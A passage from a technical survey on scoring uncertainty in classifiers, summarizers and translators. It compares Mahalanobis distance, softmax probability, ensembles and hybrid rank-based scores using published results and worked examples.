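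| Review | Feature vector | Mahalanobis distance | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, clear | (2, 0) | 1 | 0.98 |
| Familiar, ambiguous | (0, 0) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Unfamiliar, clear | (2, 6) | 37 | 0.98 |
| Unfamiliar, ambiguous | (0, 6) | 37 | 0.50 |

The two familiar reviews have the same Mahalanobis distance, so distance doesn't show that the classifier's label for the ambiguous one is only a guess. Distance does separate the two clear reviews, which have the same softmax probability, because one of them is far from anything in the training data. If that one is praise in unusual slang, the label is probably right and the large distance is a false alarm. If it is a recipe full of cheerful words, neither label is right, and the distance flags the problem while the softmax probability does not.

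Ambiguous inputs have a large distance when the classes are compact and far apart, because an input midway between two classes is then far from both means. So distance may predict errors on familiar data for one network but not another.

### Requests that a digital assistant cannot handle

In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) studied a case of semantic shift in requests to digital assistants. An assistant sorts each request into one of a fixed list of intents, such as asking for the weather, even if none of them fits. Finding these unfamiliar requests therefore also finds errors.

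They fine-tuned several language models on the supported intents, without any unsupported requests, and fitted class means and a tied covariance to the features. CLINC150, the collection of requests that Ren and colleagues also used, has 150 intents. ROSTD has 12, and its unsupported requests are mostly vague, subjective or emotional. SNIPS has only seven, so Podolskiy and colleagues held some of them out at random as unsupported. The results for RoBERTa, averaged over ten runs, were as follows in percent:

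| Dataset | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, distance | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 97.1 | 98.4 | 12.5 | 7.3 |
| ROSTD | 99.3 | 99.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| SNIPS | 95.3 | 97.6 | 18.2 | 11.2 |

Mahalanobis distance did better on all three, but the SNIPS figures are uncertain, with standard deviations of about 10 points in FPR95. The result also depended on the network. Maximum softmax probability did better with a convolutional network on SNIPS, with an AUROC of 93.7 compared with 87.1 for distance.

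The shape of RoBERTa's feature space helps explain its good results. After fine-tuning, the class means on CLINC150 were nearly orthogonal and almost equal in length, and the requests in each class clustered closely around their mean. Familiar requests therefore occupied little more than the 149 or so dimensions that 150 class means can span. Unsupported requests deviated most in the remaining directions, where familiar requests hardly vary and Mahalanobis distance is most sensitive. The features did not show this pattern before fine-tuning.

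The remaining mistakes were mostly on near-OOD requests. CLINC150 has an intent for sending text messages, and the detector accepted "read my friend's text message" as familiar. Some apparent mistakes were errors in the dataset, such as a weather request marked as unsupported.

### Mistakes on familiar text

It is harder to say whether distance also finds familiar inputs that a classifier mislabels, because some of those mistakes come from ambiguity. *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2022) compared distance with softmax probability and two methods that need more computation. A deep ensemble trains several copies of a network and averages their probabilities. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input through one network many times, switching off random units each time, and averages the results. Both methods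 lower the top probability when the copies or runs disagree.

The tasks were to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), whether a film review is positive (SST-2) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), and to find the names in news text word by word (CoNLL-2003). To measure how well each score ranked mistakes, Vazhentsev and colleagues accepted answers from the most certain to the least and plotted the accumulated errors against the share accepted. The area under this risk–coverage curve is small when the mistakes come last. Its units depend on the test set, so only figures in the same column are comparable. For ELECTRA, a transformer model with 110 million parameters, the averages over six training runs were:

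| Score | MRPC | SST-2 | CoLA | CoNLL-2003, per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 22.3 | 17.9 | 49.5 | 6.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 13.7 | 13.1 | 41.7 | 10.3 |
| … with spectral normalization | 13.4 | 11.8 | 40.1 | 7.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 14.4 | 14.0 | 43.0 | 6.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 13.0 | 12.1 | 43.7 | 4.2 |

On the three sentence tasks, distance did clearly better than softmax probability and about as well as the methods that need more computation. On names, it did worse than softmax probability, and the ensemble did much better than every other method.

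The softmax baseline did poorly on MRPC, where its result varied widely between training runs. Penalizing confident mistakes during training lowered its area from 22.3 to 14.6, almost matching Mahalanobis distance. The same penalty raised the area on CoLA from 49.5 to 57.0, so it does not reliably help.

Spectral normalization divides a layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which limits how much the layer can stretch its input. Vazhentsev and colleagues applied it to one layer near the output. Rescaling the features cannot by itself change a Mahalanobis distance, because the covariance rescales too, so any benefit must come from the effect of normalization on training. The improvements over the distance without spectral normalization were mostly small compared with the variation between runs.

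On MRPC, if people correctly relabelled the least certain 20% of answers, accuracy would rise from 88.4% to about 94.7% with softmax probability, 95.2% with distance, 95.6% with the ensemble and 96.0% with Monte Carlo dropout. Assuming all four methods started at the same accuracy, this would catch about 54% of the errors with softmax probability and 59% with distance. Checking 40% of answers would catch about 72% and 87%, respectively. The distance and dropout versions also used training penalties.

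Computing the distance takes far less computation than using an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout. *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2023) reports that an ensemble adds 400% to computation, while its own method, which combines distance with softmax probability, adds less than 5%. Monte Carlo dropout needs no extra training or storage, but the model must run many times per input. The distance needs one run and a covariance matrix, which for 768 features has about 590,000 entries, or half a percent of ELECTRA's parameter count.

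### Feature collapse

If a network discards a difference between inputs, no distance score computed from its features can recover it. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, and the second is always 0 in the training data. A network that learns to ignore the second number gives the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 10) the same feature, so the unfamiliar input gets the same distance as the familiar one. Researchers call this feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) demonstrates it on two interlocking crescents of points. Far from the crescents, an ordinary network remained certain even with an output layer designed to express uncertainty, while a network with constrained features became uncertain.

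The constraint requires feature distances to stay in proportion to input distances, within limits:

K_L × d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U × d(x₁, x₂)

Here f is the network up to the feature layer, d is a distance, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The upper limit stops small changes in the input from moving the features too far. The lower limit prevents collapse. With K_L = 0.5, the features of (1, 0) and (1, 10) would have to be at least 5 apart.

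Spectral normalization alone sets only an upper limit on how much a layer stretches differences between inputs. The lower limit comes from residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that the layer computes x + g(x). If g stretches differences by at most a factor c below 1, the whole layer multiplies any difference by between 1 − c and 1 + c. With c = 0.5, a layer can at most halve a difference, but ten such layers could shrink it to about a thousandth, so the guarantee weakens quickly with depth.

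### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Mukhoti and colleagues built their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, on this constraint. They trained networks with residual connections and spectral normalization, then fitted a Gaussian with its own covariance to each class's features. The score is the density of an input's features under the whole mixture, with each class weighted by its share of the training data. A low density means the prediction should not be trusted. If the density is high, the softmax entropy indicates whether the input is clear or ambiguous. The fitted Gaussians could also supply class probabilities, but the method keeps the softmax because the parameters that best describe the features generally do not give the best-calibrated probabilities.

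With a Wide ResNet, the density matched an ensemble of five networks at OOD detection. AUROC is in percent.

| Familiar and OOD images | Softmax entropy | Feature density | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 94.4 | 97.9 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 89.4 | 91.3 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-100 against TinyImageNet | 81.5 | 83.1 | 83.0 |

Every method did poorly on ImageNet, but the results are consistent with the case for constraining features. With a ResNet-50, the density had an AUROC of 59.4 against ImageNet-O, a set of difficult OOD images, compared with 55.5 for an ensemble of three networks. With VGG-16, the density scored 51.7 and the ensemble 56.6. VGG-16 had neither residual connections nor spectral normalization, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

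Keeping density and softmax entropy as separate scores is useful for choosing which examples to label next. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and added more in small batches from a pool in which ambiguous digits outnumbered clear ones by 60 to 1. Accuracy was 70% after 240 labels when they chose by density, but never exceeded about 50% when they chose by softmax entropy, because it kept selecting ambiguous digits.

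Rejecting probable errors, however, requires ranking predictions in a single order, and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty gives two numbers for each prediction with no rule for combining them. Mukhoti and colleagues did not test it on this task. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty, uses the method to decide which predictions to reject, but ranks them by softmax entropy alone, without using the density.

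### Combining ranks instead of raw scores

Hybrid uncertainty quantification (HUQ), which Vazhentsev and colleagues (2023) proposed, does produce a single order. Adding the raw scores would not work, because a distance may be in the hundreds while one minus the maximum softmax probability is at most 1. The distance would determine nearly the whole sum. HUQ therefore replaces each score with its rank in a reference collection, where rank 1 is the most certain:

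1. If the distance is at or below a threshold δ_min, the input counts as familiar.
2. If a familiar input's softmax uncertainty is above a second threshold δ_max, it counts as ambiguous, and its score is its softmax rank among all inputs.
3. Any other familiar input gets its softmax rank among the familiar inputs only.
4. An input that is not familiar gets (1 − α) × its distance rank + α × its softmax rank, both among all inputs.

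The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Softmax uncertainty still counts for unfamiliar inputs because a classifier often generalizes to them well enough for its probabilities to be informative.

In the example below, δ_min is 750, δ_max is 0.4 and α is 0.5. Softmax uncertainty is one minus the maximum softmax probability.

| Input | Distance (rank) | Softmax uncertainty (rank) | Type | HUQ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
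| A | 700 (1) | 0.03 (2) | Familiar | 1 |
| B | 720 (2) | 0.45 (5) | Familiar, ambiguous | 5 |
| C | 740 (3) | 0.20 (4) | Familiar | 2 |
| D | 850 (4) | 0.01 (1) | Unfamiliar | 2.5 |
| E | 1,500 (5) | 0.10 (3) | Unfamiliar | 4 |

If we reject two inputs, HUQ removes B, the most ambiguous, and E, the least familiar. Distance alone would remove E and D, and softmax uncertainty alone would remove B and C. If B and E are the classifier's mistakes, only HUQ removes both.

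Ranks have drawbacks too. E is already last, so its score would stay the same even if its distance were 15,000. The thresholds also make scores jump. If C's softmax uncertainty were 0.39, its score would still be 2, but at 0.41 it would count as ambiguous and its score would be 4.

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested HUQ on eight text tasks chosen for their ambiguity, five of them about detecting toxic or hateful language. They tuned α and the thresholds on a fifth of the training data. The areas under the risk–coverage curve for ELECTRA were:

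| Task | Softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance | HUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox (toxicity) | 27.2 | 11.8 | 11.3 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 71.0 | 66.2 | 63.7 |
| Jigsaw (toxicity) | 112 | 101 | 95 |
| Twitter (offensive language) | 887 | 913 | 878 |
| ImplicitHate (hate speech) | 380 | 386 | 386 |
| 20 News Groups (topics) | 433 | 436 | 383 |
| SST-5 (sentiment) | 446 | 459 | 434 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 3,529 | 4,693 | 3,551 |

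Distance alone did worse than softmax probability on five of the eight tasks, unlike on the sentence tasks in the 2022 study. On Amazon reviews, its area was a third larger than softmax probability's. HUQ beat both of the scores it combines on six tasks and came close to the better one on the other two. It also beat a deep ensemble on ParaDetox, 20 News Groups and SST-5.

HUQ helped little on ImplicitHate and Amazon, where a simple classifier could tell training texts from test texts by their features. Vazhentsev and colleagues conclude that the data had shifted, so most mistakes came from unfamiliar texts, which distance already handles well. But distance alone did badly on Amazon, which contradicts this explanation. It seems more likely that the classifier labelled many of the distant reviews correctly. The feature differences may not even reflect a shift, because a network can fit its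 training texts more tightly than new texts from the same source.

Hybrid scores have since become an established type. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) lists them separately from Mahalanobis distance and Monte Carlo dropout, and researchers have also applied HUQ to language models.

### The objection of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues object to detecting OOD inputs with a classifier trained only on familiar classes. A distance measures whether an input has unusual features, not whether it comes from a different source, and they argue that no refinement of the score can change this.

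By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and a model of the familiar data gives only the denominator. Suppose familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and new values follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. The squared distance from the familiar mean, x², has an AUROC of 0.86. Ranking by x itself gives 0.92, because unusually low values are almost always familiar, but x² flags them anyway. A better model of the familiar data would not help, since this one is already exact.

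They found the same conflict in real features. They fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet class in a ResNet-50's feature space, then gradually replaced the covariances with the identity matrix. As they did so, the Gaussians fit in-distribution images less and less well, but OOD detection steadily improved.

Li and colleagues also divided the distance's detection failures into those caused by missing information in the features and those caused by irrelevant directions. To estimate the first kind, they trained a linear classifier on both familiar and OOD features, which no real detector could do. With ImageNet as the familiar data, even the largest model they tested, a version of DINOv2, left an error of more than 5% on a near-OOD set. They call this error irreducible, although a linear classifier is only a stand-in for the best possible detector. For the second kind, they chose the number of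 principal components using the OOD images, which raised the distance's AUROC by more than 10 points on average across four models. But the best components for one OOD set made detection of other sets worse, so nobody could choose them in advance.

The objection also applies to hybrid scores that combine distance with softmax, because an unfamiliar input with the same features as a familiar one also has the same softmax probabilities. For some models, the sum of normalized distance and softmax scores beat either score alone on close-up photographs of textures, but it had no clear advantage on two other OOD sets.

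The objection is convincing when distance is used to judge inputs that nobody has seen, but less convincing against error prediction. Estimating p(x | OOD) requires knowledge of every other possible source, whereas anyone with labelled held-out examples can measure how often a classifier is wrong at each distance. Choosing HUQ's settings on held-out data relies on this. Error prediction also fits the advice of Li and colleagues that models should often cope with mild covariate shifts instead of flagging them, because flagging an input that the classifier labels correctly counts against the score.

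Such a measurement applies only to inputs similar to the held-out ones. Li and colleagues' network placed the dog photographs it mislabelled among the cats in feature space, and no test on held-out cats would have revealed the problem.

### Comparisons since 2025

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compares 22 scores on four image collections, using convolutional networks and fine-tuned vision transformers. It ranks the scores separately for detecting misclassified familiar images and for detecting OOD images. Scores computed from the class probabilities, including maximum softmax probability, were best at finding misclassified images with both types of network. The paper also cites a medical-imaging benchmark in which no score beat maximum softmax probability across all sources of failure.

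Softmax probability is the better starting point when test inputs resemble the training data, based on this evidence and the results on HUQ's eight tasks. The 2022 results on sentence tasks are an exception, but they come from small training sets and, on MRPC, an unstable baseline.

Distance and other feature-based scores become more useful as inputs become less like the training data. For convolutional networks, scores based on logits did best on near-OOD images, while scores based on feature geometry became more competitive on more distant ones. For vision transformers, the leading scores on distant images mostly measured the error in reconstructing a feature vector from a few principal components.

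Mahalanobis distance was rarely among the best scores on these collections, with or without Müller and Hein's length normalization. On ImageNet, however, the normalized version was the best score more often than any other, in 34% of comparisons, against 6% for the plain distance. Discarding low-variance directions improved the plain distance in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks, but not enough to make it one of the best scores.

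The study also tested whether a network's own features can indicate which scores will suit it. It trained a simple model on networks of one convolutional design, using measurements such as how tightly the classes cluster and how evenly their means are spread. The model then proposed a shortlist of about eight scores for each network of another design, without using any OOD images. The gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap left by always using the best single score. This comparison favors a shortlist because only its best score counts, but random shortlists of the same size did worse. For fine-tuned vision transformers and for 47 ImageNet models, however, random shortlists did about as well as the model's.

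## Scoring inputs and outputs in summarization and translation

Summarization and translation models have no fixed list of classes, so there are no class means to measure distance from. Researchers therefore compute the Mahalanobis distance using a single Gaussian instead of one per class, and represent each text by one averaged vector.

Most of the early tests used encoder–decoder models. The encoder reads the whole input and computes a feature vector for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. The decoder then writes the output one token at a time. At each step it computes a feature vector from the input and the tokens written so far, and a softmax turns that vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The probability of a whole output y, given an input x, is the product

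P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_T | y₁, …, y_(T−1), x)

Because each token depends on the ones before it, an early mistake can spread through the rest of the text.

### One vector per text

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, measured how unusual the input and the output are separately. If h₁, …, h_L are the encoder's final-layer vectors for the L input tokens, and g₁, …, g_T are the decoder's for the T output tokens, the two sequence-average embeddings are

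z = (h₁ + … + h_L) / L and w = (g₁ + … + g_T) / T

Averaging token vectors gives texts of any length a vector of the same size, but it dilutes local errors. If a wrong name shifts one token's vector by 10 units in a 50-token summary, the average moves by only 0.2. Averages also vary more for short texts, so a text can get a large distance partly because it is short.

### Fitting four Gaussians

The relative distance needs a broader background Gaussian to subtract. For classifiers, that background was the whole training set with the labels ignored. Without classes, this would be the same Gaussian as the in-domain one, and the difference would always be zero. Ren and colleagues therefore used general web text. Their procedure is:

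1. Run in-domain training inputs through the encoder and fit a Gaussian to their average vectors.
2. Run the reference outputs for those inputs, written by people, through the decoder and fit a second Gaussian.
3. Run a sample of web text through the encoder and fit a background Gaussian for inputs.
4. Have the model generate an output for each web text, and fit a background Gaussian to the decoder's vectors for those outputs.
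5. For a new input, generate an output and compute z and w. The input and output scores are

RMD_input = MD_in(z) − MD_web(z) and RMD_output = MD_ref(w) − MD_gen(w)

The summarization fits used 10,000 examples each and the translation fits 100,000.

Zero is not a natural threshold for RMD, although Ren and colleagues interpret a negative score as relatively in-domain and a positive one as OOD. The two Gaussians have different covariances, so their densities are equal where RMD equals log(|Σ_web| / |Σ_in|). Suppose there are 1,024 features, the two means are the same, and the web text has twice the in-domain variance in every direction. The densities are then equal at an RMD of about 710. In-domain texts average 1,024 − 512 = 512, so a typical one would have a large positive score. This offset does not affect AUROC, which depends only on the ranking, but a threshold has to come from held-out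 texts.

### References for one fit, generated text for the other

Steps 2 and 4 use different kinds of text. Ren and colleagues give two reasons for fitting the background to generated outputs: it requires no reference summaries of web pages, and a model working outside its domain may produce defective text, which contrasts more sharply with good references.

The output score therefore compares both in-domain text with general text and human writing with machine writing. Suppose one direction in the decoder's feature space reflects repetition. The references have mean 0 and variance 1 along it, and the generated web summaries have mean 2 and variance 4. Two summaries of equally familiar articles lie at 0 (fluent) and 3 (repetitive). Their relative distances are 0 − 1 = −1 and 9 − 0.25 = 8.75, so the score separates them even though neither article is unusual.

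This sensitivity could help the score predict quality, but it makes the score harder to interpret as a measure of domain. Ren and colleagues suggest something similar: output scores worked better than input scores for summarization because poor summaries look very different from references. Their comparisons do not show how much of the effect comes from the mismatch. Using generated outputs in both fits would help answer that. Until then, any threshold should come from generated in-domain outputs, since even good ones may differ from what people write.

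### BBC summaries and articles from other sources

The summarization tests used PEGASUS, a 2020 model, fine-tuned on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The near-OOD inputs were articles from CNN, the Daily Mail and Newsroom, a collection from 38 publications. The far-OOD inputs were Reddit stories, forum threads and chat dialogues.

The main baseline was perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds its own output, token by token:

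perplexity = exp(−(1/T) log P(y | x))

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens at each step. The AUROCs for telling other texts from BBC articles were:

| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit stories | Forum threads | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
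| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Perplexity over ten dropout runs | 0.497 | 0.774 | 0.976 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Input MD | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Input RMD | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Output MD | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Output RMD | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Input logistic classifier | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
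| Output logistic classifier | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, perplexity did worse than guessing because the model was generally more confident there than on BBC articles. Part of the reason may be that, for some CNN articles, the model's whole summary was "All images are copyrighted." A stock sentence like this is probably easy to predict once the model has begun it, so its perplexity can be low even though it is unrelated to the article.

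The background raised the input distance's AUROC on CNN/Daily Mail from 0.651 to 0.828, but it added little to the output distance, whose AUROC was already 0.944.

### A classifier that detects better but grades worse

The last two rows of the table come from a logistic regression trained to tell in-domain vectors from web vectors. It is closely related to RMD. If both Gaussians had the same covariance Σ, the quadratic terms would cancel:

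RMD(z) = 2(μ_web − μ_in)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ z + constant

This score is linear, like that of a logistic regression. RMD uses two separate covariances, so its boundary can be curved. The logistic regression's boundary is flat, but it is fitted to separate the two groups. Logistic regression outperformed RMD on CNN/Daily Mail with either kind of vector, and by 17 points of AUROC with input vectors.

Ren and colleagues still prefer RMD for judging quality. Its scores for other news fell between those for BBC articles and those for chats or Reddit stories, whereas the logistic scores for other news largely overlapped with those for chats and Reddit stories. A score can detect that a text comes from another source without reflecting how different that source is, but the difference matters for quality because a summarizer trained on BBC news is likely to summarize CNN articles better than chats.

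### Legal translations that no score detects

For translation, Ren and colleagues trained a small English–French model with 512 features on data from WMT15, a 2015 translation competition, and used web sentences as the background. They measured quality with BLEURT, a learned metric that scores a translation against a reference from about 0 to 1.

| Test text | AUROC, input RMD | AUROC, perplexity | Average BLEURT |
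|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out in-domain text | – | – | 0.674 |
| Law | 0.389 | 0.392 | 0.781 |
| News, 2014 | 0.798 | 0.570 | 0.731 |
| Medical | 0.840 | 0.363 | 0.643 |
| IT | 0.959 | 0.343 | 0.588 |
| Noisy Reddit comments | 0.943 | 0.633 | 0.565 |
| Subtitles | 0.969 | 0.359 | 0.552 |
| Koran | 0.957 | 0.657 | 0.491 |

No score detected the legal texts, which are OOD by origin. The highest AUROC was 0.511, for the plain input distance. The model also translated these texts better than any others, including in-domain ones. Word overlap suggests that the legal texts were similar to the training data, which would explain both results. Of the distinct words in the legal set, 48.8% also occurred in the training data, the highest share of any test set.

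The 2014 news texts show the opposite problem. RMD detected them fairly well, although their average BLEURT was higher than in-domain text's. Medical texts were even easier to detect, but their translations were only slightly worse. Quality did fall among the clearly distant sets, so distance roughly indicated which kinds of text would be translated badly.

The choice of background data mattered little for most datasets. When Ren and colleagues replaced the translation background with sentences from C4, the web collection they had used for summarization, AUROC rose from 0.969 to 0.985 on subtitles and fell from 0.959 to 0.924 on IT texts. On legal texts, where AUROC was already below chance, it fell further, to 0.269.

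### Ranking summaries by human ratings

To test whether distance also predicts quality, Ren and colleagues had paid raters grade 100 summaries from each of four sources on a scale from 1 to 5. Three people rated each summary, and the median counted. The measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of summaries:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

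τ is 1 for a perfect order, 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.256 means that the score orders about 63% of pairs correctly. The signs below are set so that a positive τ means more uncertain summaries tend to be worse.

| Score | BBC | CNN/Daily Mail | Reddit stories | Chats | All pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
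| Input RMD | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Output RMD | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Output logistic classifier | 0.199 | −0.100 | 0.091 | 0.026 | 0.213 |
| Support from the article (NLI) | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |
| Perplexity and output RMD, ranks added | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |

The NLI score comes from a separate model that predicts whether the article supports the summary. With 100 summaries, τ for an uninformative score would have a standard deviation of about 0.07. The output RMD's τ of 0.053 on BBC summaries is therefore indistinguishable from zero, while perplexity's 0.256 is clearly above zero.

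As the inputs became less familiar, perplexity predicted quality less well and output RMD predicted it better. On chats, τ was 0.314 for output RMD and 0.068 for perplexity. Output RMD also predicted quality better when all four sources were pooled, but the pooled figure needs careful interpretation.

### How pooling turns a domain detector into a quality score

Suppose there are two BBC summaries and two chat summaries, and distance orders each pair exactly backwards:

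| Summary | Human rating | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| BBC, first | 4 | 1 |
| BBC, second | 5 | 2 |
| Chat, first | 1 | 8 |
| Chat, second | 2 | 9 |

Within each source, τ is −1. Pooling creates four more pairs, each with one BBC summary and one chat summary. Distance ranks all four correctly, because the chats are more distant and their summaries are worse. With four pairs right and two wrong, the pooled τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. It is positive because distance separates the two sources, and the source alone predicts much of the quality.

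The real data had the same structure. The average rating was 3.5 for BBC summaries, 3.1 for CNN/Daily Mail, 2.3 for Reddit stories and 1.9 for chats. In a pool of four sets of 100, three quarters of all pairs combine different sources. Input RMD had an average τ of only 0.03 within sources, so, ignoring ties, same-source pairs contributed less than 0.01 to its pooled τ of 0.336, and nearly all of the pooled correlation came from differences between sources.

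Output RMD captured more than differences between domains, since its average τ within sources was 0.19, higher than perplexity's 0.15. But most of its pooled τ of 0.385 came from pairs drawn from different sources.

Pooling is a fair test if the model will receive the same mixture of inputs in use, but it is misleading if the mixture will be very different. Suppose 98% of inputs are BBC articles and 2% are chats, so that only about 4% of pairs combine the two sources. Even if output RMD ordered all of those pairs correctly, its overall τ would be about 0.09, while perplexity's would be about 0.21 even if it ordered them all incorrectly. Perplexity would therefore be the better score for a product that rarely receives unfamiliar text.

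### Adding ranks and withholding outputs

Ren and colleagues combined perplexity and distance by adding their percentile ranks, a simpler form of the rank combination described for classifiers. The sum had the best pooled τ of the scores in the table, at 0.415. A linear regression on perplexity and both distances reached 0.422, but it had to be trained on quality scores for a tenth of the data.

The strongest evidence for the rank sum comes from CNN/Daily Mail, where pooling does not affect the result. Its τ there was 0.350, while perplexity and output RMD were each below 0.19. On BBC summaries, the rank sum almost matched perplexity (0.250 against 0.256). On chats, however, adding perplexity to output RMD lowered τ from 0.314 to 0.237.

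In translation, summing the ranks of perplexity and input RMD gave a pooled τ of 0.361, compared with 0.286 for perplexity alone. Within some datasets, however, the sum did worse than perplexity. On the Koran, for example, τ fell from 0.222 to 0.161, because distance did not help tell good translations from bad ones when every sentence was unfamiliar.

Ren and colleagues also plotted the average quality of the remaining outputs against the abstention rate, the share of outputs withheld. PRR summarizes the same kind of curve.

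For summaries, the combined scores gave the highest average rating at almost every abstention rate. The rank sum rejected Reddit stories and chats first, and rejected no BBC or CNN/Daily Mail summaries until about 30% of all summaries had been rejected. So much of the gain could come from which sources were rejected. Rejecting all Reddit stories and chats, without examining any summary, would raise the average rating from 2.7 to 3.3.

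For translation, perplexity did better than distance until about 65% of outputs were withheld, after which distance did better. Few users would accept a translator that withholds two thirds of its output, so perplexity was the better single score at practical withholding rates.

Vashurin and colleagues object to rank correlation because it does not show how much quality a user gains by rejecting outputs. A curve of quality against abstention shows this gain, but it is just as sensitive to pooling.

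### Copied French and shuffled words

Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, tested Mahalanobis distances without a background term on translation, summarization and question answering. Their out-of-distribution inputs included text from other domains, text in other languages and sentences with shuffled words. For translation, they used two versions of mBART, one for English to German and one for English to Russian. The table compares AUROCs for the input distance and for length-normalized sequence probability, which ranks outputs in the same order as perplexity.

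| Unfamiliar input | German, probability | German, distance | Russian, probability | Russian, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled words | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| French sentences | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Audiobook transcripts | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Reddit comments | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

With the German model, distance detected unusual inputs better than output probabilities in every test. When given French, this model often copied the sentence with high probability instead of translating it, but the encoder's features still differed from those of normal inputs. With the Russian model, distance did better only on shuffled words, possibly because a model trained to write Cyrillic is less likely to copy French, so its probabilities remain useful for detecting unusual inputs.

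Distance had a clearer advantage in summarization. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained BART, another encoder–decoder, separately on each of four collections, and tested each model on the other three and on shuffled text. The input distance had an AUROC of at least 0.87 in all 16 tests. For the model trained on film reviews, it separated BBC articles from reviews perfectly, while sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.23.

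These collections differ so clearly that even a poor fit can separate them. The smallest, a set of debate arguments, had 1,626 training examples for a model with 768 features. By the earlier formula, new in-distribution texts would have an average distance nearly twice that of the texts used for fitting. The AUROC was still at least 0.98.

In question answering with a small T5 model, the input distance separated Russian questions from English ones perfectly and scored 0.87 on another English question set. The output distance scored 0.85 and 0.74 on the same two comparisons. The output distance had done better with PEGASUS, so either choice needs to be tested.

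How the tokens were combined also mattered. For the Russian model and audiobook transcripts, averaging the final layer gave an AUROC of 0.86, while averaging across layers and then taking each feature's largest value over the tokens gave 0.13.

Vazhentsev and colleagues found lower output quality on every unfamiliar dataset where they measured it. The German model's BLEU fell from 31 on in-domain text to 11 on Reddit comments. This supports using distance as a warning about whole sources, but they did not test whether it ranks outputs from a single source. Computing distance again took far less time than using an ensemble. In one translation test, generating the outputs and computing the input distance took 152 seconds, compared with 9,533 seconds for the ensemble.

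### Filtering that does not improve translations

In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) measured how removing the inputs a detector flags affects translation quality. They used translation models for single language pairs and fitted one Gaussian to encoder vectors. Some unfamiliar inputs were in a related language, such as Catalan given to a Spanish–English model, and others came from another domain, such as medical text. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.92 for language shifts and 0.78 for domain shifts.

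They then set each detector's threshold to remove about 20% of familiar sentences. The table shows the resulting changes in BLEU for distance and for the output's average likelihood per token.

| Shift and score | Unfamiliar sentences removed | Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | All text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain, distance | 62.7% | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Domain, likelihood | 24.2% | +3.8 | +4.3 | +4.7 |
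| Language, distance | 60.1% | +0.1 | +2.3 | +5.2 |
| Language, likelihood | 64.6% | +5.1 | +4.1 | +9.6 |

Under domain shifts, filtering by distance removed far more of the unfamiliar sentences than filtering by likelihood, but average translation quality fell slightly. Before filtering, unfamiliar sentences had a BLEU of 43.3 and familiar ones 46.9, so removing a whole domain could raise the average only a little. Within each group, the sentences removed by distance were translated about as well as those kept.

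Under language shifts, the filter raised overall BLEU by 5.2 by removing sentences in the wrong language, which the model translated very badly (BLEU of 18.3, against 60.5 for the right language). Quality on familiar text hardly changed. This is the pooling effect again, but the filter is useful here because the unfamiliar inputs do produce bad translations. Filtering by likelihood also raised quality within both groups.

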